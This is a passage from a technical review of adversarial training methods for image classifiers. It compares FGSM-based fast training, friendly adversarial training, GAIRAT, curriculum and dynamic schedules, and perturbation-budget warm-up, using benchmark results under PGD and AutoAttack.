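The robust accuracies are nearly equal and the single-step method is more than four times as fast, although free training has 3.5 to 5 points more clean accuracy. Part of the speed again comes from the recipe. The FGSM runs used shrunken images until the last three of their 15 epochs, when they switched to full-size ones. They also used mixed precision, which would have cut free training to 38.76 hours. When Wong and colleagues ran free training with the whole fast recipe and the same amount of computation, it reached only 27% to 28% robust accuracy at 4/255, but they cautioned that they had not tuned the recipe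 for it.

Free training is a fairly weak baseline at 4/255, though, because Shafahi's own PGD-2 model had beaten it by 4.5 points. That model had 36.35% accuracy under PGD-50 with a single start, compared with 30.28% for random-start FGSM under the same kind of attack. These figures don't isolate the effect of the second step, since the two training recipes differ a great deal and PGD-2 took about 174 hours on older GPUs. But they make it hard to conclude from the ImageNet results that one step gives as much robustness as more steps would.

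### Whether the robustness is real

FGSM training had previously produced networks that only looked robust, so readers had reason to doubt any new single-step result. Wong and colleagues addressed this on MNIST with exact verification. They trained two small convolutional networks at ε = 0.3, one with 40-step PGD and the other with random-start FGSM. For each test image, they then solved a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to determine whether any perturbation within the budget could change the prediction. If the solver finishes, the result is definite and doesn't depend on the network's gradients.

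At a budget of 0.1, the verifier proved that the PGD-trained network was robust on 96.7% of test images and the FGSM-trained network on 96.8%. Their accuracies under PGD at that budget were 97.66% and 97.53%, so the attack had missed adversarial examples for at most about one image in a hundred on each network. The argument for strong training attacks required this kind of evidence, and the verifier's results are stronger than any attack could give because they cover every perturbation in the ball.

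However, the program was too large to solve at 0.3, the budget for which the networks were trained, so the only results at that budget are PGD results, which are 89.90% for PGD training and 88.77% for FGSM training. The method also cannot handle the networks that people use for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and attacked them with 50-step PGD and with SPSA, which estimates the gradient of the loss from the network's outputs alone. They report that training with random-start FGSM often masked the networks' gradients, so that the networks resisted PGD but had no robustness against SPSA, and they call the earlier claims for the method misleading.

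Their networks saw only half of the usual training data because of how they split it for cross-validation, and they used a step of 1.2ε instead of 1.25ε. Neither difference seems large enough to explain such a disagreement. The verified MNIST results prove that the method does not always hide gradients, but Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures all come from PGD. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, is the better check.

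### Must the training examples fill the ball?

Wong and colleagues drew a practical lesson from their results: "Defenders don't need strong adversaries during training." They argued that a rough solution to the inner maximization is enough, even though evaluation still requires many steps and restarts. Their explanation was that the training examples have to span the entire ball.

The explanation is that a network trained on only a few perturbation values can learn to be right at those values and wrong elsewhere. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by either −ε or ε, and Tramèr's version changes it by −ε, 0 or ε. As evidence, Wong and colleagues ran PGD against a network that had collapsed and found that the successful perturbations tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the ball, whereas PGD's perturbations against a robust network clustered near the edge. On this account, a uniform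 random start prevents the problem by producing in-between values during training.

One of their own results fits this badly. In the variant that starts from the previous batch's perturbation, δ begins at zero and moves in steps of ε, with clipping at ±ε. The only values it can ever take are −ε, 0 and ε, the same three as in Tramèr's method, and yet the network reached 42.37%. Free training follows the same rule. (Code that also keeps pixels between black and white will add some other values, so the restriction is not perfect in practice.)

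Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation. They trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but before each weight update they pushed every pixel of the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε, so the network trained only on corners of the ball, as in plain FGSM. Over five seeds it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 and 0.00% for FGSM. Training on corners does no harm if the attack picks the right ones, which PGD does by computing the gradient more than once.

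This refutes the claim that examples have to fill the ball, but not the weaker claim that variety helps a one-step attack, which often picks the wrong corner. Schwinn and colleagues hold something like this weaker view. They add uniform noise to the image, take a full FGSM step from there and do not clip the result, which gives a wider variety of perturbations than the method of Wong and colleagues. They report results comparable to PGD training.

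### Or does the random start only shorten the perturbation?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered a different explanation, in which randomness has no special role. With a step of 1.25ε, consider a pixel whose gradient is positive. Its perturbation starts at a random value between −ε and ε. If it starts above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5% of the time, the step takes it to the edge and clipping stops it there. Otherwise it ends between 0.25ε and ε. The result is an FGSM perturbation, except that about three pixels in eight stop short of the edge and the gradient is taken at a nearby point instead of at the image itself.

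Their Lemma 1 turns this into a formula. For a step of size α, between 0 and 2ε, the root-mean-square change to a pixel is

> √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

if the sign of the gradient does not depend on where the pixel started. Multiplying by the square root of the number of pixels gives an upper bound on the expected length of the whole perturbation, in the ordinary straight-line sense. At α = ε the formula gives 0.82ε, at 1.25ε it gives 0.89ε, and at 2ε it gives ε, the same as plain FGSM. With a budget of 8/255, the recommended step therefore produces perturbations about as long as those of a plain FGSM step of 7/255.

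A perturbation's length matters because the error in FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this on 512 CIFAR-10 test images by setting some pixels of corner perturbations to zero, which shortens a perturbation without changing its largest entry. The linear approximation was more accurate for shorter perturbations, in both standard and PGD-trained networks.

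If length is what counts, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should work as well as a random start. With early stopping and five seeds, the three methods reached these accuracies under PGD-50-10:

| Training at 8/255 | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| Random-start FGSM, step 10/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

Reducing the step by one brightness level gained nine points and matched the random start. Early stopping saves each network before it collapses, so the table compares the networks at their best and is weaker evidence of how long each method avoids collapse. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that plain FGSM with a step of 4/255 did not collapse during training, while larger steps from the clean image made collapse more likely. The disadvantage of a shorter step is that the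 network trains only on perturbations from a smaller ball than the one it has to defend.

The lemma is weaker support for this explanation than the experiment is. It measures how far the perturbation lies from the clean image, but a linear approximation is most accurate near the point where the gradient is taken, which in random-start FGSM is the random starting point. Measured from there, and under the same assumption about signs, the pixels move by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.95ε, only slightly less than the ε of plain FGSM. Schwinn's unclipped version is also evidence against the explanation. Its perturbations lie a root-mean-square distance of about 1.15ε from the clean image, farther than those of plain FGSM, so it should have done worse than plain FGSM if shortening were the whole benefit of a random start.

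Experiments on ImageNet also suggest that a random start is not essential. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained plain FGSM there with the schedule of Wong and colleagues, and it did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. The ImageNet results above therefore do not show whether the random start helps. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the opposite of what happens on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these compute-intensive runs with other seeds.

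### Or does it help the network recover?

*Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) tracks how much the attack's perturbation raised the loss at each training step. When training failed without a random start, the perturbation ended up lowering the loss, so the network was training on images easier than the clean ones. The attack step overshoots the peak of the loss, as in the one-dimensional sine example. A one-step attack needs a step close to ε to be useful, but steps that long tend to overshoot.

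Li and colleagues argue that the random start mainly helps a network recover from this state. They measured test accuracy every ten batches instead of once per epoch, and saw that even a successful run of random-start FGSM suddenly lost robustness late in training. It recovered within a few batches, too quickly for the loss to appear in the usual plots. They think a collapsed network is still close to a robust one, and regains its robustness if the attack can find a useful direction again. A random start gives the attack a good chance of finding one, they argue, because the gradient is then computed away from the distorted region around the image.

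They tested this by training with plain FGSM, without the random start, and checking accuracy under PGD every 20 batches. Whenever it dropped by more than 10 points, they switched to 10-step PGD training until the network recovered. The network collapsed and recovered several times and stayed robust, whereas ordinary random-start FGSM under the same schedule collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Adding the random start to the version with PGD recovery made collapses much less frequent. A random start thus seems both to prevent some collapses and to end others, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account would predict the first effect.

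The recovery account also explains why the method depends on the training schedule. Wong and colleagues had noted that some learning-rate schedules and longer runs make failure more likely. Li and colleagues trained random-start FGSM with 25 seeds for a planned 100 epochs, using the step-wise schedule that is usual for PGD, and every run had collapsed by epoch 70. Runs that survived past epoch 50, when the learning rate first drops, were more robust just before they collapsed than networks trained with the short cyclic schedule. The 30-epoch recipe avoids collapse partly by ending before it begins, but gives up some robustness.

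Later researchers have mostly kept the single step but changed its size or starting point, or added a regularizer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes an objection that random-start FGSM uses perturbations of the maximum size even where a smaller one in the same direction would be more damaging, and a remedy that picks a suitable step size. Others choose a starting point for each image instead of a random one. In the LAW comparison, such starting points solved the inner maximization better and prevented collapse even with large steps. The method that came out of that comparison still uses a random start, because it gave comparable robustness for less computation. It combines the half-budget start that Tramèr and colleagues tried in 2017 with a better-chosen step and a regularizer to keep the loss surface smooth.

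## The argument that the strongest attack harms training

Single-step training uses a weak attack to save computation. Other researchers weaken the attack because they think training on the worst perturbations damages the network. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) call the min-max objective pessimistic and propose friendly adversarial training, which uses perturbations that only just fool the network.

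Earlier results gave some reason to worry that the strongest attack harms training. Mądry's small networks failed to learn under PGD training, and large networks train successfully but lose clean accuracy.

### Cross-over mixture

PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has already misclassified the image. Each further step pushes the image deeper into the region the network assigns to another class, among clean images of that class. Zhang and colleagues call this cross-over mixture. The network then has to give the pushed image one label and its new neighbours a different one.

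To show this, they warmed up an 8-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, attacked the images with PGD-20 at about 8/255, and plotted the output of one of the last layers in two dimensions. The clean images formed two separate groups, but the PGD-20 images of the two classes were heavily mixed. When PGD stopped at the first misclassification, the classes mixed much less. A 40-layer network trained on all ten classes gave similar plots.

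These plots are weak evidence that strong attacks harm training. A network warmed up on clean images has almost no robustness, and any successful attack on it moves an image's features towards another class. The mixing also happens in the network's internal representation, which training can change. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), a later paper by several of the same researchers, notes that the classes in standard image benchmarks are separated from each other. A flexible enough network could therefore label all the perturbed images correctly.

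The same paper argues that real networks are not flexible enough to fit PGD examples. A ResNet-18 and a larger ResNet-50 can fit the clean CIFAR-10 training images completely, but neither came close to zero error on PGD examples within 100 epochs. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 in training, even the error on clean training images hardly reached zero. If strong attacks do harm training, this lack of capacity is a more convincing reason than the plots.

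### What counts as a friendly example

For an image x with label y, the friendly example is the point x′ in the ball that solves this problem:

> minimize L(θ, x′, y), subject to L(θ, x′, y) − [ minimum over labels c of L(θ, x′, c) ] ≥ ρ

The constraint compares the loss for the correct label with the loss for the label the network predicts. The difference is zero when the network predicts the correct label, so requiring a difference of at least ρ, a small positive margin, guarantees a misclassification. With cross-entropy, the network must give some wrong label at least e^ρ times the probability of the correct one, or about 1.1 times for ρ = 0.1.

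The friendly example is the point with the lowest loss among those that fool the network by this margin. At ρ = 0.1 that loss can be as low as log(1 + e^0.1) = 0.74. At the worst point in the same ball, the network might give the correct label a probability of only 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If no point in the ball fools the network, the trainer uses the point with the highest loss, as in ordinary adversarial training.

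Zhang and colleagues also argue that training should match what attackers do, since an attacker only needs a wrong answer and gains nothing from a higher loss. But an attacker can choose any point in the ball, so correcting the mildest error does not protect an image if worse errors remain.

### Stopping PGD early

Finding the exact friendly example is as impractical as finding the exact maximum. The method approximates it with PGD-K-τ, a version of PGD that stops soon after the network makes a mistake:

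1. Start from the clean image, with K steps available and a counter set to τ.
2. Classify the current image. If the network is wrong and the counter is zero, stop and return the image.
3. If the network is wrong and the counter is above zero, subtract one from the counter.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step and clip the result back into the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 until K steps are complete.

τ is the number of extra steps that PGD takes while the network misclassifies the example. Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, although this product is a distance in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss.

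Take K = 10, τ = 1, a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and suppose that two steps are enough to fool the network:

| Steps taken | Largest pixel change | Prediction | Counter | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Correct | 1 | Take a step |
| 1 | 2/255 | Correct | 1 | Take a step |
| 2 | 4/255 | Wrong | 1, then 0 | Take a step |
| 3 | 6/255 | Wrong | 0 | Stop |

The attack ends after three backward passes instead of PGD-10's ten. If the third step had restored the correct prediction, the attack would have continued until the network misclassified the image again. If the network classifies an image correctly throughout, the attack runs all ten steps and produces the same training example as PGD-10. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack gets one step. With τ = 0 it would get none, and the network would train on the clean image.

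Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD-K, because the counter falls by at most one per step and so cannot reach zero before the K steps end.

### The bound behind the method

The theoretical support for friendly training is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, the probability that some perturbation in the ball fools the network:

> adversarial risk ≤ average of L(θ, x, y) + average of L*(θ, x′, y)

If the ball contains a misclassified point, L* is ρ plus the lowest loss among the misclassified points. Otherwise, L* is the highest loss in the ball. The bound requires a loss of at least 1 at every misclassified point. Cross-entropy meets this requirement when divided by log 2.

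Each image contributes either 0 or 1 to the adversarial risk. It contributes 1 once any perturbation fools the network, however high the loss is. The lowest loss at a misclassified point is already at least 1, which is enough for the bound, and using the highest loss only makes the bound looser. The second term, the loss on the friendly examples, is sufficient without the clean loss, so the bound also covers the basic method, which trains only on the friendly examples.

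The bound also answers part of the objection that weak training attacks miss damaging perturbations. If any point in an image's ball fools the network by the margin, a friendly example exists and an exact search would find it. PGD-K-τ is not exact, so it can fail to fool the network where a better attack would succeed, and the bound then no longer covers that image. Friendly training therefore still needs an attack strong enough to find a mistake, and it saves computation only after the attack finds one.

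The theorem holds for any fixed network, but the dispute is about how weight updates change the network, so the theorem does not show that training on the tighter bound produces a more robust one. A small shift of the decision boundary can be enough to classify a friendly example correctly while leaving much of the ball on the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues expect these small corrections to add up over training, which only experiments can confirm.

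### What the original experiments found

Zhang and colleagues first varied τ from 0 to 10 on CIFAR-10, training the small network and a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, K = 10 and five runs per setting. As τ increased, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose until τ was about 2 and then levelled off. Robust accuracy followed this pattern both under PGD with up to 100 steps and under the C&W attack, which here means PGD run on the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class. They concluded that τ values from 0 to 3 are enough.

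They also counted the backward passes the attack used per image. Ordinary training used ten throughout. Friendly training used considerably fewer, especially with a small τ, and the number rose as the network became harder to fool. They plotted the saving over time but gave no total. Using fewer passes shortens training only if the code stops processing images that finish early with the rest of the batch.

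The paper's best evidence that strong attacks can ruin training comes from larger budgets. ResNet-18 models were trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested at 8/255. Above 0.06, ordinary PGD training basically failed, and its robust accuracy dropped sharply. Friendly training stayed robust to PGD with τ at 0 or 1, but with τ = 3 its robustness declined above 0.09. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ordinary training failed above 0.03.

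But neither method did well under the C&W attack once the CIFAR-10 training budget passed 0.075. Zhang and colleagues explain that PGD and C&W follow gradients of different losses and so produce different examples. That explanation implies that the PGD results at these budgets overstate the friendly networks' robustness.

The main comparison used a wide 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, tested at a budget of about 8/255. It included curriculum adversarial training, which adds attack steps as training proceeds, and dynamic adversarial training, which controls how close the attack comes to converging. The friendly adversarial training runs started with τ = 0 and raised it by one at epochs 50 and 90.

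| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry) | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At 8/255, friendly training reached 89.34% clean accuracy, two points above Mądry's result, with nearly the same robustness. At 16/255, it gained four points of accuracy under PGD-20 and lost almost no clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can be robust without losing accuracy on clean images, although standard training reaches 95% on them.

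The three comparison rows were copied from an earlier paper, and those networks were not retrained. Mądry's figure dates from 2017, and a better training schedule alone considerably raises the robustness of PGD training. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of stopping early from the effect of a newer training recipe.

Other comparisons in the paper look more like a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On a wide 34-layer network, TRADES had 84.92% clean accuracy, 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20 and 54.47% under C&W. With early stopping, these were 86.60%, 55.98% and 54.29%. With MART, a loss that puts more weight on images the network misclassifies, early stopping raised clean accuracy from 83.62% to 86.40% and lowered accuracy under C&W from 53.67% to 52.28%.

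### What AutoAttack found

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained each network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 110 epochs, with and without early-stopping the PGD attack, and kept every other setting the same. The pairs of numbers in the table are the epochs at which they raised τ by one.

| Network | Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
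| ResNet-18 | Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, 40/70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, 40/100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| ResNet-18 | Early-stopped, 60/100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| Wide, 34 layers | Full PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Wide, 34 layers | Early-stopped, 40/70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| Wide, 34 layers | Early-stopped, 40/100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
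| Wide, 34 layers | Early-stopped, 60/100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

Early stopping reduced robust accuracy by about one point or less under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack in all six comparisons. It raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points. The wide network gained only two to three points, roughly as much as it lost in robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

This is the most direct evidence on the question because only the training attack changed. It also explains why Zhang and colleagues saw robust accuracy level off at small values of τ. They tested mainly with PGD, which missed most of the difference.

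The method's result on the public AutoAttack leaderboard looks better. Pang and colleagues list the entry from Zhang's group at 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which has the same architecture and almost the same perturbation budget. This shows that the submitted network is robust, but it gains no clean accuracy over TRADES. Its clean accuracy is close to that of the friendly TRADES network trained at 16/255, so it probably combines early stopping with a doubled perturbation budget during training.

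The gain in robustness is also small compared with the effect of ordinary training settings. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and reached 85.49% clean accuracy and 53.94% under AutoAttack.

### Reweighting images by how easily PGD fools them

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, usually shortened to GAIRAT, takes the idea of limited capacity in another direction. It goes back to full-strength PGD examples and changes how much each image counts. The attack records κ, the number of steps at which the network still classifies the image correctly, and the image's loss gets the weight

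> ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

which the trainer then rescales so that the weights in a batch add up to one. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1 before rescaling. An image that falls after five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005. The network thus trains almost entirely on the images that are easiest to attack. The paper reports that this greatly improves robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

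That result reversed under AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained the wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 three times with each method. GAIRAT had higher robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training under PGD-20 (67.27% against 57.50%) but lower under AutoAttack (46.41% against 53.98%). On SVHN, a ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT fell from 70.29% under PGD-20 to 38.26% under AutoAttack, nine points below ordinary PGD training.

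Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking. The weighting rule could make masking worse because it uses PGD to determine which images are safe. If misleading gradients stop PGD from fooling the network on an image, the image's weight falls almost to zero and training no longer corrects the problem. Early-stopped PGD is less prone to this because images on which PGD fails keep their full weight.

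### A trade of robustness for clean accuracy

A more recent test agrees with the 2020 ablation. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained the competing methods from scratch with their public code, at a budget of 8/255. One of those methods averages the loss on clean images with the loss on PGD examples, which is a much simpler way to favour clean accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

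| Data and network | PGD training | Averaged loss | Friendly training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% / 44.37% | 87.34% / 40.06% | 87.72% / 43.14% |
| CIFAR-10, wide 32-layer | 87.32% / 46.11% | 89.27% / 44.81% | 89.65% / 44.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% / 23.87% | 60.87% / 19.17% | 61.71% / 20.01% |
| CIFAR-100, wide 32-layer | 57.74% / 25.64% | 63.75% / 22.98% | 65.30% / 21.38% |

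Friendly training had higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than PGD training in all four comparisons, but the size of the tradeoff varied a lot. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same network on CIFAR-100, it gained 1.6 points and lost 3.9.

At the usual budget, stopping PGD early trades robustness for clean accuracy. On ResNet-18 it did better on both measures than averaging the two losses. On the wide network the two methods were nearly tied on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 friendly training had higher clean accuracy but lower robustness.

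TRADES may be an exception. Yang and colleagues report that early stopping helped both TRADES and their own method. Their ResNet-18 trained with early-stopped TRADES reached 82.96% clean accuracy and 49.83% under AutoAttack, compared with the 81.45% and 49.06% that Pang and colleagues had measured for plain TRADES on the same architecture. The two groups used different recipes, so a gap of less than one point under AutoAttack is weak evidence about the effect of early stopping.

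Training can also recover clean accuracy without weakening the attack. Wang and colleagues train one copy of the network on clean images and another on ordinary PGD-10 examples, and regularly merge their weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their method reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% under AutoAttack, better than PGD training on both measures. However, their PGD baseline for that network is four points less robust than the one Pang and colleagues trained, and their method also keeps a running average of the weights, which can raise robustness without changing the attack. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), weight averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%.

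## The argument for weak attacks early and strong attacks late

Friendly adversarial training adjusts the attack's strength for each image, but its main runs also allowed more extra steps in later epochs. Other researchers focus on this timing. They argue that early in training a network gains little from the worst perturbations, or learns worse because of them, and that it needs strong attacks only later. Some increase the number of attack steps or the precision of the search as training proceeds, and others increase the perturbation budget. The version that needs the least computation starts with no attack at all.

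### A curriculum of attack steps

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) starts from a problem with PGD training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. Cai and colleagues thought the network was overfitting to the strong attack, which it faces from the first epoch.

Their remedy borrows from curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy examples before hard ones. The attack is PGD with k steps of size ε/k, starting from the clean image, and k sets its strength:

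1. Start with k = 0, which means training on clean images.
2. After each epoch, measure the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly under every attack from 0 to k steps.
3. If this share has not improved for 10 epochs, go back to the weights from the best epoch and raise k by one.
4. Finish when the network has trained at the largest k, which is 7 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN.

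Cai and colleagues found that this basic curriculum shortened training but did not make the network more robust. One reason was forgetting, in which training on stronger attacks reduced accuracy on weaker ones. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 classified almost every image correctly under the six-step and seven-step attacks after training at k = 7, but its accuracy under the six-step attack was below 10% after training at k = 9. They therefore filled each batch with equal shares of examples from every strength up to the current k, a method they call batch mixing.

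The other reason was that a network trained on attacks of up to seven steps could still fail against longer ones. To address this, they used quantization, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the trained network processes the image. The levels are about 16/255 apart, so a perturbation of 8/255 can move a pixel by at most one level, which leaves the attacker far fewer images to choose from.

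With both additions, a ResNet-50 reached 65.93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 45.39% for PGD training. An image counted as robust only if it survived PGD with up to 100 steps, the C&W attack and black-box attacks, which do not use the network's weights. Clean accuracy was 88.49%, about six points below standard training. The ablation shows where the gain came from:

| Training (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, rounded | SVHN | SVHN, rounded |
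|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.39% | 46.27% | 19.59% | 19.59% |
| Batch mixing alone | 38.69% | 39.90% | 32.65% | 72.67% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% | 62.78% | 0.00% | 62.39% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% | 0.43% | 75.66% |

Without rounding, curriculum training produced less robust networks than plain PGD training on both datasets. The version with batch mixing resisted every attack of up to seven steps on 73.36% of CIFAR-10 test images, but it resisted the full set of attacks on only 2.85%. Like FGSM-trained networks, it had learned to resist little beyond the attacks used in training.

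Rounding then restored 63 points to this almost defenceless network, though it added less than one point to a PGD-trained one. Cai and colleagues explain that on such a coarse grid a long attack often lands on the same image as a short one, which the network has already learned to classify. But rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can stop gradient attacks from working without removing the adversarial examples. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had easily broken quantization when it was the only defence.

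### Measuring how far the attack has converged

The number of steps is a crude measure of strength, because extra steps can overshoot a maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring directly how close an attack has come to finishing its search. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the perturbed image x + δ. Their first-order stationary condition is

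> c = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g and δ·g is the sum of δᵢgᵢ over the pixels. If the loss were linear with gradient g, the first term would be the largest increase over the clean image that the budget allows, and the second would be the increase that δ has already achieved. Their difference is what the attacker could still gain.

Suppose ε = 0.1, g = (2, −1, 0.5) and δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0). The first term is 0.35 and the second is 0.30, so c = 0.05, the gain from moving the third pixel to the edge of its range. Once that pixel moves, c is zero, provided the gradient stays the same. In general, c reaches zero when every pixel has moved by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, or when the gradient is zero.

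The measure can mislead because c is zero wherever the slope is zero, even if the attack has failed. In the one-dimensional sine example, FGSM lands at δ = 1, where the loss is the lowest in the ball, but c is zero because the slope is zero. A network that masks its gradients could likewise give small values of c for failed attacks.

On an ordinary PGD-trained network, though, the measure tracked the attack's success well. Wang and colleagues sorted PGD-10 examples on CIFAR-10 into 20 groups by their value of c. Accuracy fell and loss rose steadily as c approached zero. They also trained networks with 20-step PGD at several step sizes. The most robust networks used steps of ε/2 or ε/4, and their values of c in the final epoch were closest to zero. The loss distributions hardly differed between the networks.

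### Weak examples first

Wang and colleagues tracked c over the 120 epochs of PGD training. It was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so by this measure the attack converged best when the network was least trained. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong examples early on. But c could also have been low because an untrained network has small input gradients, which make c small regardless of the attack.

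A more direct test replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and left the rest of training unchanged. The final network was more robust, and PGD converged better late in training. The share of examples with c below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. This is evidence that weak attacks do no harm early. The experiment did not weaken the late attacks, so the evidence that they need to converge well comes from the correlation between c and robustness.

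Their method, dynamic adversarial training, turns the observation into a schedule. At epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its value of c falls to the threshold

> c_t = max( c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0 )

On CIFAR-10, c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, so the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs, when nearly every image gets the full ten steps. This rule stops the search when it has converged well enough for the current epoch, whereas friendly adversarial training stops it when the network misclassifies the image.

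With a small 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

Both schedules raised clean accuracy by about six points, but only the dynamic one raised robust accuracy, and its gain was smaller under the stronger attack. The curriculum's 20-point advantage over PGD training in Cai's paper disappeared. In the wide-network results, which reappeared in the friendly-training comparison, the lead over Mądry's published model was also much smaller under C&W than under PGD-20. The benefit shrank as the perturbation budget decreased towards 2/255, where the inner maximization is easier.

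Wang and colleagues support the method with a convergence theorem. Over T weight updates, the average squared gradient of the training objective is at most

> 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L′²δ′/μ

Here δ′ is the largest value of c that the attack leaves, σ is the noise in the gradients, and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. L and L′ bound how fast the gradients can change, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its maximum in the ball. Longer training shrinks the first term toward zero but not the second, which is larger when the attack solves the inner maximization less accurately.

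The theorem assumes that the loss has a single peak in each image's ball, but Mądry's group found that PGD runs from different starting points ended far apart. The theorem also doesn't support starting with a weak attack, because a smaller δ′ always gives a better bound. Any argument for doing so has to come from what the network learns early in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples may inhibit feature learning or push the network towards overly complex features, but leave the question open.

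### Raising the budget instead of the steps

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that gradient scattering makes training difficult when perturbations are large. A slight change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to another place in the ball, and the gradient for the weights then jumps too. Larger budgets allow larger jumps.

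A classifier with one weight θ and one input x = 1 shows the effect. Its loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), which training lowers by making θ negative. An attacker who can move x by up to ε increases x when θ is positive and decreases x when θ is negative, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|)). The slope of this worst-case loss is (1 + ε)/2 just to the right of θ = 0 and (1 − ε)/2 just to the left.

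With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, so gradient descent moves θ below zero from either side and the classifier learns. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are 1.1 and −0.1, so the loss rises in both directions from θ = 0, and the best classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that linear classifiers with several classes fail in the same way once ε is large enough.

Deep networks had related problems. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tracked the first and last 2,000 weight updates. At larger budgets, the early gradients were smaller and the weights stayed near their starting values for longer. The late gradients were larger, so the weights were still fluctuating when training ended.

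Their remedy is budget warm-up, in which ε starts at or near zero and rises to its target over the first part of training. In the linear version, ε at epoch d of a warm-up lasting D epochs is

> ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min)·d/D

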